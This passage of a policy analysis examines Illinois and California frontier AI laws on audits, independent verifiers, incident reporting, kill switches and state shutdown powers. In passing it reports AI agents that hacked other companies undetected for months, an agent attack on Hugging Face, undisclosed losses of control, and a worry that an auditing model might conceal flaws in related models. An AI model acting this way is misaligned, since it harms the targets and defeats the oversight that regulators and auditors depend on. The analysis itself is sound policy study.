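Where California and New York differ, Illinois mostly follows New York. Developers must report critical safety incidents to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level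 effort to regulate frontier AI*. Illinois also adds duties on internal whistleblower reporting and bars its cities and counties from regulating AI, a broader ban than SB 53's, which covers only local rules about catastrophic risk.

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's, and the audits start a year later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also gives 2028 as the start date for transparency reports. That delay would make little difference, because California's law already requires developers to publish these reports.

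The act also sets rules on auditor access, record-keeping and publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

How much an Illinois audit reveals will depend on what the auditor has to judge. Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of the developer's compliance. Such an auditor would find out whether a company had run the tests in its framework, but might have no reason to object if the tests were poor. An auditor applying SB 1047's standard of reasonable care could have raised that objection.

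Even a narrow audit could matter outside Illinois. A company will probably use one framework for all three states, so an Illinois auditor who finds that the company broke a promise in its framework will usually have found a violation of SB 53 as well. California's attorney general could then start from the published results instead of waiting for a whistleblower.

### SB 813: voluntary verification in California

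State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 lets California approve "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), expressly allows developers to build and sell AI without hiring one or undergoing an audit. McNerney's office also calls the scheme voluntary.

The Government Operations Agency will set the criteria for approval. It must consider whether an organization has enough technical experts, sound methods for measuring risk, and independence from the companies it assesses. The companies may pay their verifiers at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Verifiers must report their methods and funding to the agency and the legislature every year, but they need not report what they found at any particular company.

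Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to volunteer. In March 2025, McNerney replaced the bill's contents with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described that version as giving civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. A later version reduced the immunity to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. Under the enacted law, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

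Suppose a model helps a criminal contaminate a town's water, and residents who fall ill sue the developer for negligence. Under the March 2025 version, the developer could have defeated the suit by producing its certificate. Under the later version, the residents would have had to overcome a presumption that the developer was careful. Under the current version, the jury would hear about the audit and decide how much it matters. The audit might matter far more if the verifier had tested for attacks on infrastructure than if it had looked only at biological weapons.

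The enacted rule is fairer to people who are hurt, since a private company can no longer in effect sell immunity. It also gives developers less reason to volunteer for verification. Those with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to volunteer, because a verifier's report may list weaknesses, and lawyers for injured people could use that list against a company that did not fix them.

### AB 1405: rules for auditors

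An SB 813 verifier judges how risky a model is. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers the more routine job of checking whether a company has the internal controls needed to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit in California must first register with the Government Operations Agency.

The act's duties fall on auditors and the agency, so it does not require a developer to commission an audit. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets these main rules on independence:

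- an auditor may not have a financial or business interest that would impair its judgment;
- it may not audit its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the company;
- it may not assign someone who held a responsible job in the area under audit at the company during the previous 12 months;
- its staff may not seek or negotiate jobs with the company while they are working on the audit.

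An earlier version would also have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law lets them join the company as soon as they finish a report. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence standards instead.

The auditor's report has to describe the results, suggest ways to fix problems, and disclose gaps in the evidence and access the auditor had. Disclosing those gaps helps readers tell whether a clean result came from a thorough audit or a superficial one. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company that paid for it, and AB 1405 requires neither to publish it, so the public may never see the disclosure.

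The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The agency may charge auditors fees to cover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors registered and split the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which could deter small specialist groups. The legislature could avoid this by paying for part of the registry.

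### Newsom's September order

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, nine days after SB 813 and AB 1405 became law. In it he cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and advise him by November 16 on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

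1. Large frontier developers would have approved verifiers stationed in their labs to carry out periodic audits.
2. Verifiers would check developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
3. Frontier models would have a "kill switch", and a verifier would keep checking that it worked.
4. Developers would have to report a range of incidents in which they lost control of a model, including the kinds that had recently come to light.

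*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom's order revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier. The order did not itself impose any of them, because a governor cannot add duties to SB 53 by order.

Newsom used his authority over state agencies to move up two deadlines. The criteria for verifiers are now due on May 1, 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires, and the registry of auditors is due by December 1, 2027, 13 months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029 because the statute sets that date. Both new deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, could relax them.

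### The November recommendations

The administration published its recommendations on November 18. The Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from four experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins; Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. According to the Governor of California, under the recommendations the state would set safety standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment.

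The new plan would go further than SB 1047, which let developers choose their own tests and safeguards. The state would write the minimum standards itself.

Developers would have to prepare containment protocols for shutting down their models and have an independent party verify those protocols. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but California would have had to seek a court order to force a shutdown.

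A shutdown order works only if officials learn of the emergency in time and the developer still controls the model. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so it could have ended before a 72-hour report was due. Legislators would also have to decide what happens to copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A new bill without SB 1047's exemption for those copies would revive the dispute over open models.

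**Incident reporting** is the easiest of the four dropped provisions to restore. The legislature could restore it by rewriting one definition, and developers would have to send only a few more short, confidential reports. New York might not even need a new law, because its new office can consider requiring companies to report more. Illinois copied the existing definition, including its gaps, so each state will have to fix its own.

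**Limits on release.** None of the four changes in Newsom's order would have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. The recommendations come closer, since a developer would presumably have to fix a model that failed a mandatory standard before releasing it. In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed a follow-up bill in October that would let the state seek orders to stop deployment, a power the legislature dropped in the 2026 rewrite.

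California's advisers also want the state to have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, a limit that SB 1047 did not contain. The governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor without human input. A cap would be difficult to write because a company could keep one engineer to approve each step and argue that a human was still involved, even if the engineer understood little of the work. A workable law would probably have to measure how much of the research the AI does, which companies don't yet measure in an agreed way.

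Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A new bill that followed SB 53's timetable would be signed in September and take effect in January 2028, at the same time as Illinois's audits. SB 53 lost its audit requirement late in the legislative process, so the November recommendations are a poor guide to what the legislature will pass.

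### What audits would add

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents mandatory audits as part of a shift from transparency to verification. Two disputes over SB 53 show what verification could add.

One is the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous only when it released the model. An auditor reading the framework a few months earlier would have had a good chance of spotting the ambiguity, and could have asked which safeguards OpenAI meant to apply. OpenAI would then have had to answer before it knew which answer was convenient.

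The other concerns the many losses of control that OpenAI had not disclosed. An auditor with access to the company's logs could have found them without waiting for the state to investigate. Audits of internal use would be especially valuable because customers and outside researchers see none of it.

Neither example shows that an audit would have prevented harm. A yearly audit can miss a model that a company trains and starts using between audits, and an auditor checking for compliance will accept a weak plan if the company follows it. Embedded verifiers, as in Newsom's order, would address the first problem. To address the second, auditors would need a standard for judging the quality of the plan. Illinois does not appear to have one, and California's advisers now want one.

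### What stands in the way

**There are too few auditors.** The California Assembly's privacy committee had given the AI auditing industry until 2030 to grow. Illinois's mandate gives it only until 2028, and California won't publish its first criteria for verifiers until 2027. AI developers also hire people with the right skills. Dean Ball, who advised on the November report by Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined OpenAI, and Cuéllar has joined Anthropic. The shortage is a reason to phase audits in, but waiting will not end it, because few people will start an auditing firm while no one has to hire one. Illinois's mandate may therefore do more to create auditors than California's voluntary scheme.

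METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the closest thing so far to a frontier AI audit after a serious incident. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article from Senator Jerry McNerney's office that was reposted on his website. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. METR also used an AI model from the same family as the ones that carried out the attack. It probably had little choice because it had to review the records of hundreds of agents, but an auditor that uses a company's model to examine that company's models has to consider whether the model might miss or conceal something. OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. A statute can improve on this by giving auditors a right to see records, as SB 1047 would have done.

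Auditors may struggle to stay independent because there are so few large frontier developers that one could provide much of an auditor's income. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still go easy on a client it hopes to keep. Stationing verifiers in the labs would improve their access but could further weaken their independence, since people who work beside a company's engineers every day may come to share their assumptions. The state could reduce the pressure to please clients by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a common fee, but neither California law does this.

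**Standards.** AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but such standards may not exist. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write one set of standards for legal compliance and a more demanding set for safety. The enacted version has no commission and instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies know the most about testing their models, but they also have an interest in standards they already meet.

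Ziosi and colleagues also ask how officials should sort the incident reports they receive, which will get harder if the legislature widens the definition of an incident. They think the state has to build up verification over time, which is consistent with the shortage of auditors and standards. But California could require companies to start keeping records that would let others repeat their tests, so that the first competent auditors would have something to examine.

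### Do stricter rules favor the largest companies?

In his order, Newsom notes that some AI company leaders have invited stricter regulation. Critics of these requests suspect that established companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. An audit costs a company with $50 billion in revenue far less, relative to its size, than one with $600 million, and a company that already has a large safety team has less left to do to comply.

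This is a modest problem under Illinois's law. Startups with less than $500 million in revenue do not need an audit. For a company at that threshold, METR's $400,000 in credits would be 0.08 percent of revenue. Even if staff and legal costs made an audit ten times as expensive, it would cost less than 1 percent of revenue.

The objection is much stronger against California's recommendation that all AI companies meet state standards and undergo independent testing. If the legislature took "all" literally, even a ten-person startup adapting someone else's model would have to compete with OpenAI and Google for a verifier. Legislators could keep the revenue threshold for audits, but they would miss a small company with a dangerous model. They could also require audits of any company whose model reaches a dangerous level of capability, whatever its revenue, but someone would first have to test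 the model.
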